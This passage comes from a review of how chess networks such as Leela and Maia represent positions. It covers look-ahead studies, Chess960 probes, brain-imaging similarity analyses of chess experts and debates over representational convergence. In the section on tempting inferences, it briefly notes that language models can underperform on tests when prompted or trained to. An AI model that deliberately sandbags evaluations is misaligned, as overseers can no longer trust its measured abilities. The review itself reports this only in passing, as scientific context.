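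The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it stores for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece, that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position again, replacing the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. At the tenth layer, doing this to the square of White's follow-up move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first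 move, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head often carried information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Removing that connection reduced the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy.

In a network that wasn't trained on human games, Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 attention heads attend to squares a knight, bishop or rook could reach. Maia-3's knight head therefore doesn't necessarily come from training on human games. Both networks process the board square by square, which makes such heads easy to learn.

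The puzzles are atypical positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the evidence was weaker in the rest. Position A would also need a different test because White's first two moves in the main line both capture on d5. The informative square would be e7, where White wins a piece on the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) continued this work on the same network and identified further heads involved in look-ahead.

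A network can also look ahead correctly and then choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used the logit lens to read Leela's move preferences after every layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They selected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" for closer study. About 87% involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead.

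Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these forgotten puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker. Leela's later layers put more weight on keeping its own king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

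This doesn't prove that caution caused every failure. With the same change, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles it had never solved at any layer, so part of the benefit may be that puzzles reward aggressive play. But Leela's training did not favor the wrong moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates its training data, on average 93% of the search went to the correct move.

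If Maia-3 kept its bishop in Position A instead of capturing on d5, that reluctance would not have to come from imitation, because Leela developed a similar caution without imitating human moves. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 can represent a threat and still play a bad move. Leela shows a similar pattern, so this is not specific to imitation either.

### Chess with shuffled pieces

Human games and self-play games both begin from the same starting position. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each side's back row but keeps almost all the other rules, so familiar openings no longer help, while ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. If a network has learned general concepts, they should carry over to Chess960.

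Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a 270-million-parameter network trained by Anian Ruoss and colleagues. The network learned Stockfish's evaluations of positions from human games instead of the players' moves. It is only a partial control because the positions it saw were still ones that people reach.

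Lomasov and colleagues took six concepts from a published set of standard chess positions. Experts then chose 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. The table shows the accuracy of the best-performing type of probe, trained on standard positions.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
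| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

A knight outpost is an advanced square where the opponent can't easily drive the knight away. Across all three types of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the range as 10 to 20%, but no fall in its main results exceeds about 15%, even as a proportion of the original accuracy.

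The sample is small. If a probe is right on 75% of 40 positions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{40}} \approx 0.07,$$

or seven percentage points. A fall of four points for one concept could easily be chance. Accuracy fell in all 18 combinations of concept and probe, which is more persuasive, although the probes shared the same positions and so weren't independent tests.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the probes may partly explain the drop in accuracy on Chess960 positions. A probe trained on standard positions could learn that a knight on a particular square usually means an outpost, and then fail in Chess960 even if the network represents outposts in general. Different experts also labelled the two sets of positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions were often even less accurate, but they had far fewer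 training examples.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from around 80 to 85% for well-defined concepts in early layers to typically 50 to 65% by the fifteenth of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as "alien". However, two of their three probes read only the numbers from which the network computes its estimate for the chosen move. By the later layers, those numbers may mostly reflect how good the move is, and information about outposts may remain elsewhere or take a form that a simple probe can't read. The third probe used the whole input sequence, but it was much less accurate overall, so its failure in deep layers is hard to interpret.

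Results from AlphaZero are another reason for doubt. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts from the same published set in the last layer before AlphaZero's network splits into one part that predicts moves and another that evaluates the position. The directions they found for these concepts separated new positions correctly 92% of the time. They used activations for the whole board, and their measure may not be directly comparable with Lomasov and colleagues', but their result still shows that concepts don't have to disappear in the late layers of a strong network.

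People also do worse in unfamiliar positions. In the study that Chassy and Gobet describe, specialists playing outside their own openings lost enough skill to make a grandmaster perform like a master. Human expertise also depends partly on familiar patterns, so a drop in performance in Chess960 doesn't distinguish the network from a person.

The sizes of the two losses are harder to compare, because the specialists faced ordinary positions from other openings and Chess960 is a bigger change. Lomasov and colleagues say the network plays at 2750 in standard chess and closer to amateur level in Chess960, which would be a much larger loss than the specialists'. A fair comparison would give people and the network the same Chess960 problems.

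The forgotten puzzles are a different test of unusual positions. Sandmann and colleagues think these exact positions most likely never occurred in Leela's training, and suggest that its caution is sensible in ordinary games but misleading here. Leela still represented the right continuation but used that information badly. Weak play in Chess960 could have the same cause, which Lomasov and colleagues' probes can't detect.

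### Isolating the effect of imitation

AlphaZero and Maia-3 differ in architecture, size and strength as well as training data. AlphaZero combines information from neighbouring squares step by step, while Maia-3's attention heads can connect any two squares at once. If a feature appeared in only one of them, any of these differences could be the cause.

A cleaner experiment would train networks of the same design and size on human moves and on self-play, then compare them at equal strength. Monroe and colleagues built most of what this requires. They trained networks of one design on human moves (3 to 79 million parameters) and on Leela's self-play games (2.5 to 191 million). The 5-million-parameter Maia-3 and the 4-million-parameter self-play version would be a reasonable starting pair. But they looked for sparse features only in Maia-3, so they didn't make this comparison, and neither did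 the other studies of self-play networks discussed here.

Strength is the hardest thing to match, because a network that predicts the choices of a strong search will usually play better than one of the same size that predicts club players' moves. Researchers could use games from an earlier, weaker stage of self-play, but those games would also contain different positions. They would do better to train several networks of each kind at different strengths and check whether the difference between human and self-play training persists at every strength. They would also need to train each network with several random seeds, because a single pair of networks could differ by chance. The four AlphaZero runs differed on the Ruy Lopez even though they had the same design and training method.

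"Imitation" also combines the influence of the positions a network sees with that of the moves it learns to predict. Each can come from human play or not, and existing networks cover three of the four combinations.

| | Learns human moves | Learns an engine's choices or evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from human games | Maia-3 | The network Lomasov and colleagues tested |
| Positions from self-play | People would have to choose moves in these positions | AlphaZero and Leela |

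Chunking theory suggests that the positions seen in training matter most, because learners form chunks from the arrangements they see often, as Gobet and Jackson's students did. If networks learn in a similar way, a network trained to predict engine evaluations of positions from human games should group pieces much as Maia-3 does, even though it was never trained to predict human moves.

Researchers could test this with arrangements of pieces that are common in human games but rare in self-play, and vice versa. For each arrangement, they would measure whether a network's response to the whole exceeds the sum of its responses to the individual pieces. If each network showed this effect mainly for arrangements common in its own training positions, exposure would explain the grouping. If all the networks showed it for the same arrangements regardless of frequency, the demands of the game would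 be a more likely cause. If only the networks trained on human moves showed it for arrangements common in human games, that would be evidence that imitation itself has an effect.

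## Similarity between positions in expert brains and in networks

Representational similarity analysis compares a player's brain scan with a layer of Maia-3 by looking at the relations between positions in each. A researcher can't compare the two number by number, because no spot in the player's cortex corresponds to, for example, the 512th activation on d5. The method needs only that both systems respond to the same set of boards. It directly tests the similarity criterion, which is whether positions that produce similar responses in one system also do so in the other.

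### From responses to a correlation

White's capture on d5 wins a piece in Position A but not in its variant A′, where the black queen is on d8. B and B′, an invented pair, also look nearly the same, but only B has a winning combination.

The researcher first records each system's response to each position. A network's response is the list of activations at one layer. A person's response is measured with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity and gives one number for each small block of tissue, or voxel. Suppose three voxels respond to A with 2, 4 and 6, to A′ with 3, 5 and 7, and to B with 6, 2 and 4.

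Next, the researcher turns each pair of responses into a distance, commonly one minus their correlation. The responses to A and A′ rise and fall together, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0, even though A′ produces more activity overall. The responses to A and B correlate at −0.5, so their distance is 1.5. These distances fill the dissimilarity matrix. Its size depends only on the number of positions, so three voxels and 65,536 activations produce matrices of the same size.

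Four positions make six pairs. All the distances in the table below are invented. The appearance column is 0 for boards that look nearly the same and 1 for the rest. The tactics column is 0 if the combination works on both boards or on neither, and 1 otherwise.

| Pair | Appearance | Tactics | Beginner | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and B′ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
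| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A′ and B′ | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A and B′ | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A′ and B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Finally, the researcher correlates two columns. If $d_i$ and $e_i$ are their distances for pair $i$, and $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are the averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)(e_i - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2 \sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}}.$$

The beginner's distances have a correlation of 1 with appearance and −0.5 with tactics. The expert's have a correlation of 0.5 with each. (The beginner's negative value is a side effect of using so few boards. The lookalikes always differ in tactics, and here they make up a third of all pairs.)

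The appearance and tactics columns could also come from two networks, one that stores only where the pieces stand and one that stores only whether the combination works. Each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the expert, so a fairly high correlation between a brain and a network doesn't show what the two have in common.

### Twenty experts and forty boards

Most brain-imaging studies of chess have examined where experts' brains are more active. *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies and found that experts show greater activation than novices in areas such as the fusiform gyrus, which is involved in visual recognition. But two positions can produce the same amount of activity in different patterns, so we can learn little from these results about which positions an expert's brain represents as similar.

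Costantino, Bilalić and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, scanned the brains of 20 experts and 20 novices and applied similarity analysis. The experts had official or online ratings of at least 1800, so many may have been well below master strength. The novices knew the rules and could recognise checkmate, but had no formal training.

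Everyone saw the same 40 boards. On 20 of them, a player could force checkmate. Each of the other 20 matched one of these except for a single pawn, which prevented the mate. Costantino and colleagues also classified the boards by what they called strategy, with five types based on the pieces and ideas involved, such as mates with queen and rook or with knight and bishop.

The players saw boards one after another and judged whether each was better than the one before. According to Lichess' *Science of Chess*, the boards came in runs of 80, each shown for 2.5 seconds with a one-second gap between them. Chase and Simon gave their players more time than that to memorise a position.

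For each brain region, Costantino and colleagues calculated the distance between a person's responses to the two boards in each of the 780 possible pairs of 40 boards. They then correlated these distances with three tables of zeros and ones, one each for visual likeness, strategy and checkmate. Visual likeness matched the brain data about equally well in both groups. Strategy and checkmate matched better in experts, in parts of the parietal lobe, intermediate visual areas, the premotor cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory.

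The checkmate result is more informative than the strategy result because strategy overlaps with appearance. A board with queens and rooks looks different from one with knights and bishops, and Costantino and colleagues acknowledge this visual component. The pawn twins largely remove that problem for checkmate. Experts' brains responded more alike to boards that shared a mate, even though each of those boards looked most like one without a mate. A description that lists only familiar groups of pieces would not capture this similarity, since a board and its twin share most of their groups.

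However, the task may have produced part of the effect. A mate is better than nearly anything else, so an expert who spots every mate will judge a mate better than a preceding non-mate, and will never judge a non-mate better than a preceding mate. Mates and non-mates would then lead to different answers and button presses, which the premotor cortex helps to prepare. Costantino and colleagues list corrections for head movement and for the overall signal, but not for these responses. The parietal and visual results are harder to explain this way, though the feeling of having found a win could still affect them.

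The judgements provided another dissimilarity matrix, in which two boards counted as similar if players were evenly split over which was better and dissimilar if they always preferred the same one. The experts' matrix looked much like the checkmate table, while the novices' had no obvious structure. Neither matrix showed any sign of strategy, so the experts' brains distinguished types of mate that made no visible difference to their choices. As with a successful probe, finding this information in the brain doesn't show that the players used it to decide.

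### Fewer dimensions

Costantino and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the brain responses occupied. They split the variation between boards into independent directions, known as principal components. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$th direction, the participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The ratio equals 1 when all the variation lies in one direction, and equals the number of directions when they all have the same variance. With three directions, variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of $10^2 / 66$, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one of them. Variances of 4, 3 and 3 have the same total but give $10^2 / 34$, or about 2.9. For 40 boards, the ratio can't exceed 39.

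Most brain regions had a lower participation ratio in experts than in novices. Costantino and colleagues connect this to chunking and template theory, which they say predict more compact neural representations. In the abstract of their longer account, *Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain*, they add that the experts' compact codes keep the details needed to evaluate a position precisely. They also report that experts rely less on sensory areas to represent positions and more on frontal and parietal networks that serve many kinds of task.

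The connection to chunks is weak. In chunking theory, a chunk saves space in short-term memory because one pointer can stand for five pieces. The theory doesn't predict how the activity of thousands of voxels should vary from board to board. One could even argue the opposite, that expertise might spread the responses over more dimensions, because a player who knows thousands of chunks can tell apart boards that look much the same to a novice.

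A lower ratio can also arise without any grouping. Suppose a novice's variances are 4, 3 and 3, and an expert's are 14, 3 and 3 because a strong response to checkmate adds 10 to the first. The ratio is then 2.9 for the novice and 1.9 for the expert. The lower ratio might therefore just reflect the stronger checkmate signal. Noise could also contribute. Adding 3 to each of the variances 8, 1 and 1 raises the ratio from 1.5 to 2.4, so novices would have a higher ratio if their responses to the same board were less consistent than experts'.

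Compact responses also occur outside chess. In Mack, Preston and Love's *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex compression during concept learning* (2020), people learned to sort pictures of insects into categories, and the researchers counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variation in brain activity. Activity in one frontal region was more compact when the rule depended on one feature than when it depended on three. The most likely reason is that people who need only one feature can ignore the others, and experts looking for checkmate may do the same. However, in *Effective learning is accompanied by high dimensional and efficient representations* (2017), Evelyn Tang and colleagues linked good learning to more dimensions.

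An older experiment is closer to a test of stored patterns, because it used boards both with and without those patterns. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) scanned eight experts with an average rating of 2108 and 15 hobby players. The players had to decide whether a board held exactly four knights and bishops. Half the boards came from master games and half had the pieces scattered at random. A control task used the same kinds of board but asked whether there were exactly 15 pieces, which did not require players to identify the pieces.

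The experts were better only at the chess task, and they kept an advantage on random boards, where familiar patterns couldn't guide them. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this to better recognition of individual pieces. They linked piece recognition to activity where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, and pattern recognition to activity in the middle of the collateral sulci, on the underside of the brain. This fits the idea that experts recognise arrangements as well as pieces, but it doesn't show which arrangements. To test for a particular one, a researcher could run the castled-king interaction test in the scanner.

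### The same analysis inside a network

The same laboratory compared players with networks in *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players* (Costantino, Gunay and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained two networks separately and joined them end to end. The first turned a picture of a board into a list of pieces and squares. The second was a version of AlphaZero that had learned from recorded games instead of self-play. They then ran 5,000 board images through the combined system.

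For every layer they built a dissimilarity matrix $D_{\text{layer}}$, and fitted it with three others:

$$D_{\text{layer}} \approx \beta_1 D_{\text{pixels}} + \beta_2 D_{\text{pieces}} + \beta_3 D_{\text{value}}.$$

The three measures on the right show how much two boards differ in pixels, number of pieces, and Stockfish's evaluation. Visual detail mattered most in the early network layers, and Stockfish's evaluation mattered more in the later ones. In the players' brains, areas at the back mainly carried visual information, and areas further forward carried strategic information. Costantino, Gunay and colleagues concluded from this parallel that expert people and expert networks have aligned representations.

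But they built much of this order into the network. The part that reads pictures comes first, so pixels are bound to matter most there. The last layers they examined belong to the part that estimates who will win, so those layers were almost certain to reflect the value of the position. A network that played chess nothing like a human would show the same progression if it started from a picture and ended with an evaluation.

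Costantino, Gunay and colleagues also analyzed the brain data and the network data separately. For the brains, they trained classifiers to tell types of board apart, and for the network, they fitted the matrices above. They did not correlate a brain region's matrix with a layer's, which would have measured alignment. Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) repeated the conclusion in a conference abstract with the same title, covering 20 experts and 20 novices instead of the earlier 20 and 13. They called the similarity "striking" but gave no figures for it.

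### Whose errors, and whose games?

To compare people and networks directly, Costantino, Gunay and colleagues set the players' pattern of errors on the 40 boards, which they had worked through online, against those of two networks. The AlphaZero version described above was right on 58% of the 5,000 boards, while Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play, was right on nearly all of them. Experts' errors were closer to Leela's, and non-experts' errors were closer to those of the AlphaZero version. The researchers suggested that long training without human supervision might be essential for behaving like an expert.

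The self-play network resembles experts and the one trained on recorded games doesn't, but this isn't good evidence against imitating people, because the recorded games were probably played by computers. The paper describes its AlphaZero version only as publicly available. The layer names in its results, including 20 numbered "residual blocks", match a public program called *pytorch alpha zero*, whose documentation says that it trained on 2.5 million games known as the CCRL dataset. Leela Chess Zero's *A Standard Dataset* (2018) explains that these games come from CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, and Chessprogramming wiki's *CCRL* describes the people behind the lists as enthusiasts of "engine versus engine testing". If the study did use this program, the network trained on recorded games learned to copy computers, and neither network imitated people.

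Even with human games, the difference in strength would distort the comparison. The similarity measure was one minus the Euclidean distance between two error patterns, which depends heavily on how many errors each side makes. Suppose that, out of 40 boards, an expert gets 4 wrong, Leela gets 1 wrong and the weaker network gets 17 wrong. Leela's mistake is on a board the expert solved, while the weaker network fails on all 4 boards the expert got wrong and on 13 others. Leela would still score as more similar to the expert, because its results differ from the expert's on only 5 boards, compared with 13 for the weaker network.

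| | Expert and Leela | Expert and weaker network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in common | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Boards where only one is right | 5 | 13 |
| Distance, divided by its maximum | $\sqrt{5/40} = 0.35$ | $\sqrt{13/40} = 0.57$ |
| Similarity | 0.65 | 0.43 |

The measure puts the expert closer to Leela, simply because both are usually right. A fairer one would subtract the agreement that two systems would reach by chance given their accuracy. If $o$ is the share of boards on which they agree (both right or both wrong) and $e$ is the share expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

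$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

In this example, the value is about −0.04 for the expert and Leela and 0.26 for the expert and the weaker network, which reverses the order. The real error patterns may not behave like these invented ones, but we can't determine from the published measure whether they do.

Networks trained on human games are much better at predicting human moves. Even in the least favourable case that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested, the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100 as well as any version of Leela or Stockfish predicted moves at the rating level where it did best. This is compatible with strong networks agreeing with strong players about forced mates whatever they were trained on, because spotting a forced mate has a right answer and most moves in ordinary games don't.

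Shared errors would also be poor evidence of shared representations. Suppose a player and a network both play for a mate that a pawn prevents. The player may have overlooked the pawn, while the network's activations may record it correctly but give the attack too much weight. Errors can also change while the representations stay the same. Jiao and colleagues removed most of Maia-2's low-rating errors on their test positions by retraining only its output layer, which left the activations feeding that layer unchanged.

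### The missing comparison with Maia

No published study appears to correlate Maia's dissimilarity matrices with players' brain data or their judgements of similarity. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), which maps chess research on people, engines and language models, describes these research traditions as "normally separated". For Maia-3, the closest comparison is in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, which draws a parallel with human planning depth. This is an analogy between two trends that were not measured on the same positions.

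Researchers could test this largely with existing material by running the 40 boards through Maia-3 without any game history, at a low and a high rating, and correlating each layer's matrix with those of the novices and the experts. If skill changes brains and networks in the same way, the matrices from the high setting should correlate more strongly with the experts' than those from the low setting do, and this advantage should shrink or reverse for novices.

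Similarity judgements would be cheaper to collect than brain scans. In *Expertise-dependent mental representation in chess*, players judged how closely tactical patterns belong together. The experts' judgements formed four clusters, one for each tactic, and intermediate players' clusters were similar but looser. Measuring the distances between a network's representations of the same patterns would show whether it groups them the same way. But Bilalić and Gobet's pairing experiment showed that such judgements depend on the instructions, so a network might match a master under one instruction and not under another.

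Any such study would have to deal with appearance. In the table of invented distances, a network that stored only the placement of the pieces had a correlation of 0.5 with the expert, the same as one that stored only tactics. A partial correlation removes what both owe to a third matrix. For the expert $X$, a network $Y$ and appearance $V$, it is

$$r_{XY \cdot V} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XV}\, r_{YV}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XV}^2)(1 - r_{YV}^2)}}.$$

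For the tactics network, this gives $(0.5 + 0.25)/0.75$, or 1. For the other network, nothing is left to compare once appearance is removed. Real data would be much less tidy, and researchers would need to know how well one expert's matrix predicts another's. If two experts' matrices have a correlation of only 0.2, a network whose matrix has a correlation of 0.15 with an expert's is doing well.

Maia-3 also makes the comparison harder because it has separate numbers for each square. A board and its twin differ by one pawn, so their raw activations will probably be close in the early layers, regardless of what the network has computed about the mate. Averaging over the 64 squares would reduce this effect but would also lose information about location. Researchers should choose a method before looking at the results, because eight layers, two ratings and 20 brain regions already allow 320 comparisons,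 and about 16 of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

The 40 boards are better suited to studying expertise than imitation. Nearly any strong network should separate mates from non-mates, so Maia-3 and a self-play network might fit the experts equally well. To isolate the effect of training on human games, researchers could take two networks of equal strength and the same design, one trained on human games and the other on self-play games, and pick the boards on which their matrices disagree most. They could then check which network better matches players' judgements of those boards.

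## What human training data does and does not tell an interpreter

Maia-3 learned from human games, language models learn from human writing, and many vision models learn from photographs that people have labelled. A researcher interpreting one of these systems may assume from its training data alone that it represents things the way people do. Chess is a good domain for testing when that assumption fails, because programs can label many of its concepts, engines can evaluate moves, and some networks learned the game without training on human games.

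### Three tempting inferences

AlphaZero trained on no human games, yet it has many familiar chess concepts, as well as some that grandmasters had to learn from it. Finding a measure of king safety in Maia-3 therefore doesn't show that the concept came from people. But AlphaZero doesn't rule out the possibility that a network trained on human moves ends up with only human concepts. The clearest counterexample to the idea that human data produce only human concepts comes from vision, where a network learned from human data but organised it in an unfamiliar way.

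A human label can also fit a feature that doesn't represent the labeled concept. The attention head in Maia-3 that looked like a fork detector turned out to play almost no part in forks by pawns. Checking only the positions that activate a feature most strongly can mislead a researcher in the same way. Suppose 100 of 10,000 positions contain a fork, and a feature is active on 90 of them and on 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. Only 31% of the positions that activate the feature contain a fork, but if forks activate it most strongly, the top 20 positions will all contain one.

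Weak output is also unreliable evidence that knowledge is missing, because Maia-2 still represents simple threats when it imitates weak players. Jiao and colleagues found that at ratings where it chose the wrong move, 93.7% of its moves did not address the relevant concept, as moving or defending a threatened piece would. Retraining the output layer cut this to 4.1%, although a shortcut may explain part of the drop. They draw a parallel with language models, which can underperform on tests when prompted or trained to, but they don't claim that the mechanism is the same. Maia-2 receives a rating and learned from players at that rating, whereas a language model told to write like a beginner has no such scale to follow.

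### Same moves, different workings

A network's moves can't settle how it represents a position, even if they match human moves perfectly. Suppose Black is choosing between two moves, one of which puts a bishop on d6, aimed at the pawn on h2. In some invented training data, Black prefers the bishop move when White has castled. A rook then stands beside White's king ($r = 1$) and three pawns stand in front of it ($q = 1$). In these games, either both are true or neither is. The other move always has a score of 0, and two networks score the bishop move differently:

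$$s_{\text{pattern}} = 2rq, \qquad s_{\text{sum}} = r + q.$$

The first network stores one pattern for the whole group, like a chunk, while the second adds up relations between pieces. Both give the bishop move a score of 2 if White has castled and 0 if not, so their move probabilities are identical on all the training data.

A new position can separate them. If the rook is beside the king but the pawns have advanced, the first network gives the bishop move 50% and the second gives it 73%. However, a third network could also add up the relations, but ignore any total below a threshold:

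$$s_{\text{threshold}} = 2\max(0,\; r + q - 1).$$

| Around White's king | Stored pattern | Plain sum | Sum with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook and pawns | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Only one of the two | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The stored pattern and the sum with a threshold give the same output for every position. Even the interaction test for chunks gives $I = 2$ for both if the researcher applies it to the move's score.

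To tell the two networks apart, the researcher has to intervene. Suppose one board has only the rook beside the king, and another has only the pawns in front. The researcher runs the first board but replaces the network's internal number for the pawns with the one from the second board. In the threshold network, both relations are now present and the bishop move rises to 88%. The pattern network has only the product $rq$, which is zero on both boards, so copying it doesn't change the move. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on observed data and still differ under intervention.

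*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* compares two networks that draw the same skull, and the picture shows each network's output for every input. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing the ones they liked. Changing single weights in it could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. The second was trained conventionally to reproduce the skull, and changing its weights distorted the picture in meaningless ways.

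The paper suggests that large language models may have similarly disordered internals. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This is thin evidence about an old model. The paper acknowledges that such errors can become less common as models grow, but points out that they can give better answers without having less disordered internals.

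### Why training might still favour similar solutions

The invented networks show what is possible, but training is much more likely to produce some solutions than others. No network has room to memorise every arrangement of pieces. Storing common parts of positions and reusing them takes far less space, and many of the same parts are useful to any chess player. This could lead networks and people to similar solutions even if neither copied the other.

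In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument, proposing that capable models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one; larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, whereas small ones may each reach a different one; and training favours simple solutions.

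Their second reason depends on networks having more capacity. The reply based on limited capacity is a separate argument, and it is weaker when networks are compared with people, because Maia-3 needs to compress a position much less than a player does.

Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that do well on many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system may rely on shortcuts. Predicting chess moves is a narrow task, and drawing one skull is narrower still, so the disordered skull network doesn't contradict them. But chess removes another obstacle they mention, that a photograph and its caption contain different information, because a player and a network can be given exactly the same board.

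### How far capable models agree

Huh and colleagues measured agreement with nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, they listed the $k$ items that each model placed closest to it, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and calculated the average overlap:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of tasks were more alike. Better language models also grouped Wikipedia captions more like the way vision models grouped the matching pictures. But the highest agreement score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

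Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise even when models don't become more alike. Wider networks score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they shuffled which picture went with which caption and recalculated the scores. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the items at once, but stayed near 0.85 on one that compares nearest neighbours. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

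*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the correction, showing that its treatment of the best match over many layers can make the trend disappear. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to be more similar to vision models. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the overall arrangement.

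*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by adding more items. A language model and a vision model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, but only 0.8% among 15 million. Two models of the same kind still shared 35 to 62% in the larger collections. When the paper compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between language and vision stayed about the same, so the models seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Newer language models also stopped becoming more similar to vision models as they improved on reasoning tests. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in the larger collections to their size, because the ten nearest neighbours get closer as a collection grows.

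The size of the collection would also matter in chess. In a small set of mostly endgames, almost any network might place Position A near other middlegames. Only a much larger set would show whether the positions closest to Position A shared its appearance or its tactics. The brain-imaging study of chess experts used 40 boards, so the ten nearest neighbours of any board would be a quarter of the set. Agreement between a network and the experts on those boards could show only that they represent positions in roughly similar ways.

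*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to treating even genuine convergence between models' representations as evidence of a single underlying reality, since the models may have learned the same spurious correlations. The same objection would apply if Maia-3 and a self-play network represented chess positions similarly.

### Comparisons with human judgements

Models could agree with one another and still differ from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared a neural network with people in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They used 4.7 million human answers, covering 1,854 objects, from a task in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They simulated the task with VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, by finding the two images with the most similar activations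 and treating the third as the odd one out.

A small number of dimensions could explain each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16. The similarity tables built from these dimensions had a correlation of 0.55. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as being food, while more of the network's concerned appearance, such as being round. VGG-16 learned from human categories, so training on human data does not guarantee human concepts.

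One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues' three methods for checking what the dimensions responded to had all seemed to support the human labels. The mismatch appeared only when they compared the dimensions directly with human ones. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out using different dimensions, much as the invented chess networks choose the same move.

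The results for language are mixed. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* found that models based on large language models best explained how people judged similarity across vision and language. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger language models were more similar to people across ten dimensions of meaning, but size explained only about 21% of the variation, and the models differed most from people on animacy.

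*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's judgements of sentences fairly well, but matched the pattern of similarities between sentences less well. In the better of its two studies, correlations for sarcasm and Gen Z slang were 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between people. Good agreement on individual answers therefore overstated how alike the models and people were, and move-matching accuracy could do the same for chess networks and human players.

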